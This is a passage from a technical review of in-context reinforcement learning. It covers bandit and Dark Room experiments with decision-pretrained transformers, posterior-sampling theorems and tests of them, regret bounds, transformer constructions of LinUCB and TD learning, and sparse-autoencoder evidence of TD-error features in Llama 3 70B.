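In this example, always taking the top action would lose nothing, because the two arms are mirror images and pulling either gives the same information. Sampling only wastes some pulls on the arm that is probably worse. Always taking the top action can do worse when an arm's rewards carry no information about the other arms. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 in every task, while arm 2 does so with probability 0.9 in 30 per cent of tasks and 0.1 in the rest. The ideal output starts at 70/30 in favour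 of arm 1. A model that always takes the top action pulls arm 1, gets no information about arm 2, and so stays at 70/30 forever. In 30 per cent of tasks it loses an average of 0.3 per round, so its expected regret grows linearly. This is the same lock-in as the greedy algorithm's, and it happens even though the model's probabilities are correct. A model that samples pulls arm 2 with probability 0.3 each round until it has tried it once. A reward on that first pull raises the probability that arm 2 is best to 0.79, and a failure lowers it to 0.05.

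Training gives the model calibrated uncertainty, and sampling from its predictions turns that uncertainty into exploration. But this can't produce exploration through actions that are useful only for the information they reveal. For example, a third arm might never give a reward but show which of the other two is better. It is not the best arm in any task, so it never appears as a label and the ideal model gives it probability zero. RL² could learn to pull it, because its objective adds up reward over the whole series of episodes. Moeini and colleagues report that tasks with rare rewards remain hard for agents without a strong enough incentive to explore thoroughly, and that some researchers address this by counting only the reward from later episodes.

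### Bandits, and a model that outdid its data source

Lee and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer on five-armed bandits. They drew each arm's mean uniformly between 0 and 1 and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the rewards. The records contained up to 500 pulls from random policies, some of which heavily favoured one arm. The team then measured the transformer's performance on 200 new bandits.

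On fixed datasets, the model matched Thompson sampling and chose much better arms than the greedy rule, which can pick a bad, rarely pulled arm after a few lucky rewards. When the model gathered its own data for 500 rounds, its regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. It still performed comparably to them when the noise level changed, and even when the Gaussian rewards were replaced with rewards of 0 or 1, which it had not seen in training.

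The Thompson sampling baseline was partially misspecified, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because it assumed a Gaussian prior with the right mean and variance when the true prior was uniform. A close match with this baseline is good evidence that the model explores competently but only weak evidence that it computes the exact posterior.

The most striking bandit result comes from linear bandits, where each arm's rewards carry information about the other arms. Each arm has a fixed list of features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are unknown and vary from task to task. Lee and colleagues used ten arms but only two weights, and generated the records with a version of Thompson sampling that treats the arms as unrelated. The trained transformer had much lower regret than that algorithm and came close to LinUCB, a variant of UCB that receives the features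 as input. The transformer did not receive the features and had to learn the structure from a million training examples.

The result shows that a model can learn to explore more efficiently than any behaviour in its training contexts, which a model that faithfully copied those contexts could not do. Saying that it outperformed its teacher would be too strong, though. Thompson sampling supplied the contexts, but the labels came from someone who knew each task's best arm.

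### Rooms, boxes and borrowed labels

For tasks with several states, Lee and colleagues used a Dark Room of 10 by 10 squares with 100-step episodes. They trained the model on 80 goals and tested it on the other 20. The episodes of random movement used as context earned an average reward of 1.1. Given one such episode, the model earned 61.5. If the episode included a visit to the goal, the model went straight there. When it gathered its own data, it solved new rooms faster than algorithm distillation and reached a higher final return than RL².

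The comparison with algorithm distillation calls for some caution because both transformers had contexts of 100 steps, or one episode, and Laskin and colleagues had found that algorithm distillation needs two to four episodes for near-optimal learning in small grid worlds. On random data, the difference in training targets probably matters more than the context length. Algorithm distillation learns to act somewhat better than the behavior in its context, while the decision-pretrained transformer learns to predict the best action as well as the context allows.

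Further tests changed what the model had to infer. In one, the goal stayed in a corner but the effects of the movement commands were scrambled. Given 100 random steps, the model worked out all 20 new scramblings and matched the optimal return of 83. In another, it was given expert routes to two goals and combined parts of them into a route to a third, although it had been trained only on the first two tasks. It also learned to find the right one of four coloured boxes from camera images, but with only four possible tasks, that experiment provides little evidence about generalisation.

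All of this depends on knowing the optimal action. To test how much, Lee and colleagues trained 80 reinforcement-learning agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that changes the weights. They used the finished agents to supply the labels and the agents' earlier experience to supply the records. The resulting transformer did about as well as the one with perfect labels and still beat algorithm distillation on the same data. A competent trained agent can therefore supply the labels in place of an optimal one, but this requires training such an agent for every task.

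### What the theorem assumes

Lee and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, any given sequence of states and actions is as likely under the model as under posterior sampling.

The model's predictions must equal the ideal ones for every possible context. A second requirement, called compliance, is that whoever chose the actions in the training records knew nothing about the task beyond what the record shows. Random policies and Thompson sampling satisfy it, but an expert does not, because an expert's choice of arm 1 is itself evidence that arm 1 is good. A model trained on expert records would learn to use that evidence, and when it gathered its own data it could treat its own random pull as an expert's recommendation. If compliance holds, the ideal model is the same whichever algorithm produced the records, provided they cover the same possibilities. This is why random training data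 can lead to purposeful exploration.

The third requirement concerns tasks with several steps. Posterior sampling draws one task and follows its optimal policy for a whole episode, whereas the model described so far draws a new one at every step. If the goal is equally likely to be at the left or right end of a corridor, the model may step left, then right, and make no progress. The theorem therefore covers a modified version, which also reads the actions it has taken in the current episode and treats them as if an optimal policy had chosen them. After one step to the left, it continues left. The two versions are identical in bandits, but the Dark Room experiments used the simpler one, which Lee and colleagues call a convenient approximation.

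Known results on posterior sampling then carry over. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, the expected regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order

$$C\, H^{3/2} S \sqrt{A N},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The loss per episode shrinks towards zero. $C$ is the largest factor by which any task is more common in testing than it was in training. For a task that never occurred in training, $C$ is infinite and the bound is empty. The 20 held-out goals in the Dark Room are such tasks, so the model's success there is an experimental finding that the theorem does not predict. For linear bandits with $d$ features, a similar argument gives regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, against $\sqrt{KT}$ for Thompson sampling that ignores the features of the $K$ arms.

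Later papers do not always repeat the conditions. Moeini and colleagues write that the equivalence holds under specific conditions, but *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) calls it rigorously proved and describes the trained transformer as forming a posterior over tasks, sampling one and following its optimal policy. The theorem concerns only the output probabilities, and a network could produce them without carrying out any of these steps. Experiments can test whether real networks produce the right probabilities.

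### Testing trained models

Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, trained models only to predict the best action and tested them for two properties that every posterior sampler must have. They define a posterior sampler broadly, allowing any prior, not only the one that matches the training tasks, and any fixed rule for choosing an action once a task has been drawn.

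The first property is that contexts with the same sufficient statistics must lead to the same action probabilities. Sufficient statistics are a summary that keeps all the information in the record about the unknown quantities. In a bandit with Gaussian noise of known variance, or with payouts of 0 and 1, the number of pulls and total reward of each arm are sufficient. In the example with two mirrored tasks, the action probabilities must be the same after a payout of 1 then 0 from arm 1 as after 0 then 1.

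The second is the martingale property. The model's present prediction must equal the average of its future predictions over possible continuations of the record, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns to them. If that average were higher or lower, the present prediction should already have moved in that direction. In the same example, where the output is 80/20, suppose arm 1 is pulled next. A reward of 1 has probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ and would raise the probability that arm 1 is the best arm to 0.941. A reward of 0 has probability 0.32 and would lower it to 0.5. The average is $0.68 \times 0.941 + 0.32 \times 0.5 = 0.80$, the present value.

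Chen and colleagues tested the first property by altering contexts without changing their sufficient statistics. One alteration sorts the pulls from lowest to highest reward. The other replaces each arm's rewards with their average plus fresh noise, adjusted so that the arm's total stays the same. They compared the model's action probabilities before and after the change for each of 5,000 bandits. They then used Hotelling's test, which extends the t-test to several quantities at once, to check whether the average difference was zero for every arm. This is more lenient than requiring equality for each bandit, because random errors can cancel in the average.

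The second property requires a model that predicts rewards as well as actions. The original DPT predicts only actions, so Chen and colleagues built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in records of Thompson sampling, much as algorithm distillation would. For each test, they generated 5,000 continuations of one starting context. They ran both kinds of test on Gaussian, 0-or-1 and linear bandits, with contexts of various lengths.

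| Model | Same statistics, same probabilities: tests failed | Martingale property: tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56 of 56 | not testable |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

Most of the p-values are extremely small, and even the weakest rejection for the original model has a p-value of about 0.0002. Sensitivity to order is only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the original model and DPT′ so that order could not affect them. Sorting therefore made no difference, but both models still failed every test with replaced rewards, and DPT′ still failed every martingale test.

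GDPT failed every test in Gaussian bandits, even though its regret and its choices on fixed datasets closely matched those of Thompson sampling. Regret curves that match Thompson sampling's therefore can't establish the posterior-sampling interpretation, although they had been the main experimental support for it.

### How much the violations matter

The theorem still holds because it is conditional, but its first assumption, that the trained model matches the ideal predictor on every context, fails. Few people would expect a four-layer network to match it exactly, so the size of the mismatch matters more, and p-values are a poor guide to that. With five arms and 5,000 pairs of contexts, a p-value of $10^{-300}$ requires an average shift only about half as large as the standard deviation of the shifts. If the shifts are typically one percentage point, the average violation is less than one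 percentage point.

The altered contexts also differ from the training data. The replacement noise is uniform between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.58, nearly twice that of the real rewards. Long contexts in which rewards rise steadily from start to finish also almost never occur in training. An exact Bayesian who knew the size of the noise would ignore both differences. A trained network has had no chance to learn to ignore them, so these tests partly measure how it handles unfamiliar input. Chen and colleagues also gave their models positional encodings, which Lee and colleagues had left out because order usually carries no information.

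The martingale results for DPT′ have a more specific weakness. Its reward predictor learns what the *best* arm pays, but the test uses it to simulate rewards for whichever arm the model samples. In the earlier bandit, where arm 1 pays with probability 0.6 and arm 2 is good in 30 per cent of tasks, the correct forecast for a pull of arm 2 is a payout with probability 0.34. A perfectly trained DPT′ would forecast 0.9 if its reward prediction depends on the arm it has sampled, and 0.69 if it doesn't. Arm 2 therefore pays too often in the simulation, and its probability of being best rises on average from 0.30 to about 0.43 or 0.38, respectively, after one step. So even an ideal DPT′ can fail this test. The rejections for GDPT are better evidence, because GDPT trains on the rewards that actually followed.

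Because of these violations, the regret bound can't be assumed to hold for a trained model. The model may still explore well, since UCB isn't a posterior sampler either and explores very well. But even small errors in the model's probabilities can matter. After a few unlucky pulls, the best arm may have a posterior probability of 1 per cent. A model that outputs 0.01 per cent instead is wrong by less than one percentage point, but it will take about a hundred times as long to try that arm again. Such an error barely changes measures that average over arms and contexts, so finding it would require looking at long runs that start badly.

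### Learning without the right answers

The method's practical weakness is its reliance on accurate labels. Suppose one label in five is an arm chosen at random from a five-armed bandit. The ideal output for the best arm then can't rise above 0.84, however much evidence accumulates, so a model that samples its actions will keep pulling inferior arms in at least 16 per cent of rounds. Its regret grows linearly because part of its apparent uncertainty comes from noise in the labels, which more experience can't remove.

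Berkes, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning through Bayesian Fusion of Context and Value Prior*, deal with poor data by taking exploration out of the network's predictions. Their system, SPICE, uses a transformer with several separate output heads, each of which estimates the value of every action, meaning the reward to expect from taking it and continuing from there. The heads learn from recorded rewards, so the recorded actions needn't be good. Their average serves as a prior estimate $m_a$ for action $a$, and the less they disagree, the more confidence the prior gets. SPICE expresses this confidence as a number of imaginary pulls, $N_a$. In a bandit it then picks the arm with the highest value of

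$$\frac{N_a m_a + n_a \bar\mu_a}{N_a + n_a} + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{N_a + n_a}},$$

where $n_a$ and $\bar\mu_a$ are the real pulls and average reward of the arm, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $t$ is the round. The first term blends prior and experience, and the second is an explicit UCB bonus. In tasks with several states, the system also weighs each earlier step by how similar its state is to the current one.

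Berkes and colleagues prove that the expected regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\sum_{a \neq a^*} \left( \frac{32\sigma^2 \log T}{\Delta(a)^2} + 4 N_a \left| m_a - \mu(a) \right| \right) + O(1).$$

The first part grows logarithmically, as it does for UCB, and the second is a one-time addition caused by a wrong prior. They conclude that bad training data can delay the system by only a constant amount.

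That constant can be enormous. The sum covers only the inferior arms, so any loss from underrating the *best* arm must be part of the $O(1)$ term. Suppose the best arm has a mean of 0.9 but a prior estimate of 0.2, while another arm reliably averages 0.5. Before its first real pull, the best arm's score passes 0.5 only when the bonus reaches 0.3. With noise of 0.3, that takes at least $e^{N_a/2}$ rounds, where $N_a$ is the number of imaginary pulls the prior counts as. If the prior counts as 10 pulls, the wait is about 150 rounds. If it counts as 100, the wait is around $10^{21}$ rounds, so in practice the arm is never tried. The bonus therefore protects against a bad prior only if the prior counts as few pulls. Berkes and colleagues mention that a systematically wrong prior can slow early adaptation. Their theorem for tasks with several states avoids this problem by making the bonus larger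 when the prior is more confident, but it assumes that the value estimates gathered during the task are correct on average.

The priors were evidently modest enough in the experiments. On five-armed bandits, after training with randomly chosen arms as labels, SPICE had the lowest regret of the learned methods over 500 rounds, close to that of UCB. The decision-pretrained transformer's regret was about a hundred times higher. In a Dark Room, with random movements as training data, SPICE quickly adapted to new goals, while the decision-pretrained transformer earned almost no reward.

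These comparisons are weak evidence against the original method, which was never meant for the kind of labels they used. In the bandits the label was a random arm, and in the Dark Room it was the last action of a random policy, so a model that predicts the labels perfectly acts at random. The experiments do show that SPICE can learn something useful from data in which the recorded actions are worthless, which is the more common situation outside a simulator.

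Other methods change the training target. According to Berkes and colleagues, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* keeps the imitation but gives more weight to actions that seem better than average. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, drop the action labels altogether. Their transformer reads the history and predicts the value of each action, and its training target is the reward just received plus the highest predicted value at the next step:

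$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} \hat Q_{t+1}(x_{t+1}, a').$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the whole history up to the next decision. On random training data, this did much better than predicting the recorded actions.

At test time the model always takes the action with the highest value. This can still be an exploratory action, because the values include rewards from later in the same trial, and later choices can depend on what earlier ones revealed. In the bandit with the safe arm, with ten rounds left, pulling arm 1 throughout earns 6.0 on average, while trying arm 2 once and staying with it only if it pays earns about 6.15. An accurate value for arm 2 is therefore higher, and a model that takes the highest-value action explores without sampling. With one round left, it would choose arm 1. A decision-pretrained transformer that always took its most probable action would choose arm 1 in both cases.

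Accurate values are hard to learn from a fixed dataset, though. If an action is rare in the data, its value is largely a guess, and taking the maximum in the target tends to select guesses that are too high. The guarantee proved by Lin and colleagues therefore weakens as the data cover the possible histories and actions less thoroughly, even if the recorded actions were good.

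## Which reinforcement-learning algorithms can a transformer represent, and what is guaranteed?

With suitable weights, a transformer can run LinUCB, Thompson sampling, temporal-difference learning and several other standard algorithms in its context. The proofs that such weights exist are the strongest results, but they don't guarantee that training will find those weights, and proofs about training need heavy assumptions. A trained model that acts like one of these algorithms may compute its actions in some other way. Experiments are needed to establish what a particular model computes, and the evidence on that is more limited.

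### One framework for both kinds of imitation

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) treats algorithm distillation and decision pretraining as cases of one procedure. A data-gathering algorithm $\pi_0$ generates a history of interactions in each randomly drawn task. An expert $\pi_E$ labels every step with an action, and the transformer learns to predict that label from the history up to that step.

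The methods differ in what information the expert is given. In algorithm distillation, the expert is the data-gathering algorithm and receives only the history so far. In decision pretraining, the expert is given the task and outputs the best action. Lin and colleagues add an intermediate case, where the expert isn't given the task but estimates the best action from the complete record, including later steps.

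The transformer sees neither the task nor the future, so the most it can learn is the expert's average behaviour given the history:

$$\bar\pi_E(a \mid D_{t-1}, s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_E(a \mid D_T, M) \mid D_{t-1}, s_t\right].$$

Here $D_{t-1}$ is the history, $s_t$ the current state, $D_T$ the complete record and $M$ the task. The average is over all tasks and continuations that fit the history, weighted by their probability. For algorithm distillation, $\bar\pi_E$ is the source algorithm. For decision pretraining it is Thompson sampling, in line with the theorem of Lee and colleagues. In the intermediate case it is close to Thompson sampling only if the labels are about as uncertain as the evidence in the complete record. Labelling each record with its best-looking arm therefore works only when the records are long enough to leave little doubt about which arm is best.

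### Regression inside the layers

To show that a transformer can represent LinUCB, Lin and colleagues write down weights that carry it out. LinUCB assumes that an arm with feature vector $a$ has mean reward $a^\top w$ for some unknown $w$. It estimates $w$ from the earlier pulls by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights,

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \sum_{j<t} (r_j - a_j^\top w)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

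and gives each arm the score

$$a^\top \hat w + \alpha \sqrt{a^\top A_t^{-1} a}, \qquad A_t = \lambda I + \sum_{j<t} a_j a_j^\top.$$

If every arm has its own feature, the second term becomes $\alpha / \sqrt{\lambda + n_a}$, where $n_a$ is the number of times arm $a$ has been pulled, and the rule is essentially ordinary UCB.

The difficulty is that a transformer has no built-in operation for solving a regression. It can, however, approach the solution by gradient descent, with one step per layer. In an attention layer, the current position has a query vector, and each position it can read has a key vector and a value vector. The layer multiplies the query by each key and uses the results as weights in a sum of the values. A gradient step on the squared error has the same form:

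$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \sum_j (a_j^\top w - r_j)\, a_j.$$

Let the query be $(w, 1)$, where $w$ is the current estimate. Let the key for pull $j$ be $(a_j, -r_j)$ and its value be $-\eta a_j$. The dot product of the query and key is then $a_j^\top w - r_j$, the prediction error on that pull. The sum of the values, weighted by these errors, is the gradient step.

The construction uses ReLU attention, which sets negative weights to zero, so one head (a separate copy of the attention computation) handles positive errors and another handles negative ones. A third head applies the penalty. The feed-forward part of the layer adds momentum from the previous step, which gives accelerated gradient descent. This reduces the number of layers needed for $T$ rounds from order $T$, as in plain gradient descent, to order $\sqrt{T}$.

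The bonus requires $A_t^{-1}a$ for each arm. This vector also minimizes a quadratic function, so further layers find it in the same way, for all arms at once. The last layers compute the scores and turn them into probabilities with a softmax. A softmax gives every arm a nonzero probability, so strictly speaking the transformer imitates a soft version of LinUCB, which picks high-scoring arms with probability close to one.

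Thompson sampling for the same bandits draws $w$ from a Gaussian posterior. Multiplying independent standard normal numbers by the square root of the posterior's covariance matrix gives them the correlations required for this draw. Lin and colleagues prove that transformer layers can approximate this square root through the Padé decomposition, which uses ratios of polynomials.

For tasks with several states, their construction implements UCB-VI. This algorithm estimates where each action leads from counts of past transitions, adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions, and computes values backwards from the last step of the episode to the first. For episodes of $H$ steps, $2H + 8$ layers are enough, however many episodes the history contains. But the transformer must be wide, because with $S$ states and $A$ actions, each token needs a vector of order $HS^2A$ numbers. For a grid of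 81 squares, five moves and 20 steps, as in a small Dark Room, that is about 656,000 numbers, before any constant factor.

The constructions are sufficient, but trained networks evidently don't need them. Lin and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 100,000 histories of LinUCB runs on bandits with ten arms, five features and 200 rounds. Its regret was lower than that of Thompson sampling and the greedy rule and only slightly higher than LinUCB's. For these dimensions and $\lambda = 1$, their formula for the regression step alone gives more than 1,500 layers for even a rough approximation, so the trained network can't have used this construction.

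### What the regret bounds guarantee

The main theorem limits how much the trained model's total reward can differ from that of the average expert. For rewards between −1 and 1, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\left| \mathrm{Reward}(\hat\theta) - \mathrm{Reward}(\bar\pi_E) \right| \le c\, T^2 \sqrt{\mathcal{R}} \left( \sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N} T / \delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon} \right).$$

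Here $n$ is the number of training records, $c$ is a constant, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the number of noticeably different behaviours the network can represent. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how far the network with the best available weights is from the average expert, and the constructions make it small. The distribution ratio $\mathcal{R}$ compares the expert's histories with those in the data. The factor $T^2$ arises because the model can err in each of $T$ rounds, and each error can change the reward from the rest of the run by up to $T$.

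Adding this gap to the regret of the imitated algorithm gives a regret bound for the transformer, averaged over the tasks. Below, $G$ stands for $T^2\sqrt{\log(\mathcal{N}T/\delta)/n}$, $d$ is the number of features and $K$ is the number of episodes, so $T = KH$ for UCB-VI.

| Imitated algorithm | Layers (order) | Regret of the algorithm (order) | Addition for imperfect imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
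| LinUCB | $\sqrt{T}$ | $d\sqrt{T}\log T$ | $G$ |
| Thompson sampling, linear bandits | $\sqrt{T}$ | $d\sqrt{T}\log(Td)$ | $\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\,G$ |
| UCB-VI | $2H + 8$ | $H^2\sqrt{SAK} + H^3S^2A$ | $G$ |

The term in the last column vanishes with unlimited data, leaving the transformer as good as the algorithm it imitates, but it dominates with a realistic amount. For LinUCB, $\log \mathcal{N}$ can be of order $T^{3.5} d^2 A^3$, where $A$ is the number of arms. Reducing the term to the size of LinUCB's own regret takes about $T^{6.5}A^3$ records, or around $10^{18}$ for 200 rounds and ten arms. The experiment used only 100,000 records, yet the transformer came close to LinUCB. The bound is therefore far too loose to explain why training works so well, though it does show that the transformer can match the algorithm given enough data.

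The guarantee is also weaker than a regret bound for LinUCB itself. LinUCB's loss per round keeps shrinking as it runs, but the transformer's guarantee covers only a number of rounds set before training, and the added regret grows faster than $T^2$ for a fixed amount of training data. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues found that their transformers did not generalise well to longer runs or shifted reward distributions. A network that had learned LinUCB as a general procedure should have worked on longer runs, so these failures suggest that the transformers had learned an approximation that was good for the histories they trained on.

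The theorem also assumes that training finds the weights that maximise the likelihood of the data. Gradient descent on a deep network does not guarantee this, so the theorem addresses whether there is enough data but not whether the optimiser succeeds.

### The price of data from another algorithm

The distribution ratio is

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\bar\pi_E(a_t \mid D_{t-1}, s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid D_{t-1}, s_t)}\right],$$

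where the average runs over histories that the average expert itself would produce. Each factor compares how likely the expert and the data-gathering algorithm were to take the same action.

Take five arms and ten rounds. Let the expert be UCB with a fixed rule for ties, so that it picks one arm with certainty after any history, and let the data come from uniformly random pulls. Every factor is $1/(1/5) = 5$, and the product is

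$$\mathcal{R} = 5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625.$$

A random policy makes any particular sequence of ten choices once in 9.8 million records on average, so the histories that arise when the trained model acts like UCB rarely appear in its training data. The bound contains the factor $\sqrt{\mathcal{R}} = 3{,}125$, and offsetting it requires 9.8 million times as many records. If UCB also gathers the data, every factor in the ratio is 1, so the ratio is 1. This is the case for algorithm distillation, however long the run.

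When the labels name the best arm, the relevant expert is Thompson sampling, which is random. Suppose it gives one arm a probability of 0.8 and the other four 0.05 each. If the data come from choosing arms uniformly, such a round multiplies the ratio by an average of $5 \times (0.8^2 + 4 \times 0.05^2) = 3.25$. The ratio therefore grows more slowly than for UCB, but still exponentially once Thompson sampling has begun to favour an arm. Random records still lead to the same ideal model as better ones, but the amount of data needed to get near it can differ greatly.

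A small share of expert data can greatly reduce the distribution ratio $\mathcal{R}$. If one record in ten comes from the expert, any history is at least a tenth as common in the data as under the expert, so $\mathcal{R}$ can't exceed 10. Lin and colleagues varied this share in five-armed bandits with 200 rounds, using records from Thompson sampling, uniform pulls, or mixtures of both. Regret increased with the distribution ratio, consistent with the theorem. But the transformer trained only on uniform pulls still imitated Thompson sampling for about the first 30 rounds, which is much better than the bound guarantees.

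One likely reason is that the ratio treats every sequence of pulls as a separate case, while a bandit learner needs only each arm's number of pulls and average reward. In ten uniformly random rounds, a particular arm gets six pulls and the others get one each in about one of every 1,900 records, because this can happen in 5,040 orders. A network that has learned to ignore order can learn from all 5,040.

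### The ceiling on imitation

A perfect copy of a source algorithm can't outperform it. The probability of a complete history in task $M$ is a product of three kinds of factors:

$$P_M(D_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_M(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\; \pi(a_t \mid D_{t-1}, s_t)\; P_M(r_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The task determines the state transitions and rewards, and the algorithm determines only the action probabilities. If the transformer gives every action the same probability as the source algorithm does after every history, both produce the same histories equally often and have the same expected reward and regret in every task. A perfect copy of the greedy rule therefore abandons the best arm as often as the greedy rule does. More training data doesn't help, since it only brings the model closer to its source.

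How well the transformer can perform depends on what it imitates. Laskin and colleagues' transformers learned faster than the algorithms that produced their training histories because those histories, as recorded, already showed faster learning. In decision pretraining, the limit is Thompson sampling, which isn't always the best rule. When Lin and colleagues trained a transformer this way on bandits that pay 1 or 0, its regret matched that of Thompson sampling, and UCB had lower regret than both. A transformer trained to imitate UCB on such bandits matched it almost exactly.

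A model trained to imitate a source algorithm can outperform it only by deviating from it. Training for reward instead, as in RL², removes the limit that imitation places on performance. Lin and colleagues suggest such online training as a way to surpass existing algorithms, but their theorems don't cover it.

### Temporal-difference learning, one step per layer

When a model is trained for reward or for accurate values, the training data doesn't specify which algorithm to use. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) studied which algorithm emerges in policy evaluation, a simpler problem where the model estimates the value of a state under a fixed policy. This value is the expected total reward from that state on, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

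Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates values by comparing successive predictions. Describe each state $s_j$ by a feature vector $\phi_j$ and estimate its value as $w^\top \phi_j$. After a move from $s_j$ to $s_{j+1}$ with reward $r_{j+1}$, the TD error is

$$\delta_j = r_{j+1} + \gamma w^\top \phi_{j+1} - w^\top \phi_j.$$

The temporal-difference error $\delta_j$ is positive if the reward and the next state together turned out better than the old estimate. The algorithm moves $w$ in the direction of $\delta_j \phi_j$.

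Wang and colleagues prove that each layer of a transformer can perform one such update on all the transitions in the context. They use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Each transition becomes a column with three entries: $\phi_j$, $\gamma\phi_{j+1}$ and the reward. A last column holds the state whose value is being estimated. With the weights they construct, each layer changes only the bottom entry of each column. In the transition columns, that entry starts as the reward and becomes the TD error under the current $w$, although the network never stores $w$ explicitly. In the last column, it becomes the negative of the estimated value.

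For example, suppose state A leads to B with no reward, B leads to the end with a reward of 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$. All value estimates start at zero, and each update corrects the whole error. In the first layer, only the move from B produces an error, so the value of B rises to 1. In the second layer, the move from A produces an error of 0.9 because B's value is now 1, so the value of A rises to 0.9 and no errors remain. Each layer carries the reward's effect back by one state, so the network's depth limits how many steps ahead its value estimates can account for, even if the context contains every transition needed.

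Wang and colleagues then trained a three-layer network from random weights on 4,000 randomly generated chains of states. They trained it only to estimate values well and left every weight free to change. Averaged over 30 runs, the final weights closely matched the construction, up to a rescaling that makes no difference. The network could also have represented another method, residual gradient, but it learned TD instead. This is much stronger evidence for an algorithm than matching regret curves, because the weights show which computation the network performs. Networks with softmax attention gave the same overall result. But TD learning did not appear when either the transitions or the features were the same in every task.

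Less has been proved than the experiments suggest. Wang and colleagues prove that once a one-layer network's weights have a certain form, the expected training updates keep them in that form, but they do not prove that training reaches it. One layer is also a special case because $w$ starts at zero, so the term for the next state vanishes and the layer learns from immediate rewards alone. The comparison of successive predictions, which gives TD learning its name, begins only in the second layer.

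Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, go from evaluating a policy to improving one. They show that a single layer of linear attention can perform an update of either SARSA or actor-critic. SARSA learns the values of actions with a TD error, and actor-critic adjusts a policy and a value estimate together. They also prove that training converges to the right weights at an exponential rate, which they describe as the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning.

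The guarantee holds only if training starts near the solution and uses sufficiently varied tasks. The training target at each step is the exact SARSA or actor-critic update, so the network is being taught a known formula. The transformer only takes the current parameters and a trajectory and returns new parameters. A separate program turns the new parameters into a policy, gathers the next trajectory and feeds it back. In the SARSA version, that program also explores by taking a random action with some fixed probability.

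More recent work extends the theory to other algorithms and architectures. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) study how such algorithms emerge. The latter studies Q-learning, which estimates the value of acting optimally from data gathered by acting differently. *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs its algorithms with standard softmax attention, which language models use, but states that this construction implies nothing about what trained softmax models do.

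### Traces inside a language model

The theorems don't cover models trained on text. In the framework of Lin and colleagues, such a model would continue a text as the average writer in its training data would. Nobody knows what learning algorithm, if any, those writers followed, or which distribution of tasks the text represents. Only examining a language model's internal computations can show whether it uses something like TD learning.

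Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3 70B language model in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*. In their first task, the model chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose again to earn a reward. The first choice never earned a reward directly, so a learner had to value it by the reward that came later. Over 30 episodes, Llama often learned the best policy, while the 8-billion-parameter version stayed roughly at chance. Q-learning described Llama's choices somewhat better than a model based only on immediate reward, and far better than one that repeats earlier actions.

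The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of each of the model's 80 blocks. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents this activity as a combination of a few active features, which are often easier to interpret than single neurons. In block 34 they found a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error of a fitted Q-learning model and jumped when a reward or a transition was unexpected. Setting this feature to zero made Llama significantly worse at the task and made its choices less like those of Q-learning. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation did not make its choices less like those of Q-learning.

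Two other tasks gave similar results. In a 5 by 5 grid, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents better when its context contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones. Removing four features whose correlation with the TD error was at least 0.75 clearly reduced its accuracy. In the last task, which had no rewards, Llama predicted the next place in a random walk through a network of 15 places. TD learning can also estimate which places tend to follow in the longer run. The errors of a learner that does this correlated with a feature at 0.60, compared with 0.18 for the surprise of a learner that only counts transitions. Removing the best-matching feature lowered prediction accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent.

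The interventions are stronger evidence than the correlations. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variation, and it was the highest among the features of 80 blocks, so it may be partly due to chance. But the interventions could use a stricter control. A feature that hardly correlates with the TD error may also be rarely active, in which case removing it would have little effect anyway. An equally active feature unrelated to reward would be a better comparison. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they also don't know which circuit computes the errors or whether other language models contain similar features.

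The experiment also gave Llama considerable help with exploration. In the two-choice task, a random policy made the decisions in the first seven episodes. Seven random episodes include any given one of the four possible paths with a probability of about 0.87. The best path was therefore usually in the context by the time Llama began to choose, and Llama only had to identify it.

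## Do general-purpose language models explore in bandit tasks?

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play simple bandits with no extra training. The models chose for themselves from the first round, without initial random choices like those Llama had. Only one of the dozens of combinations of model, prompt and settings they tried explored well.

### Two bandits and 32 prompts

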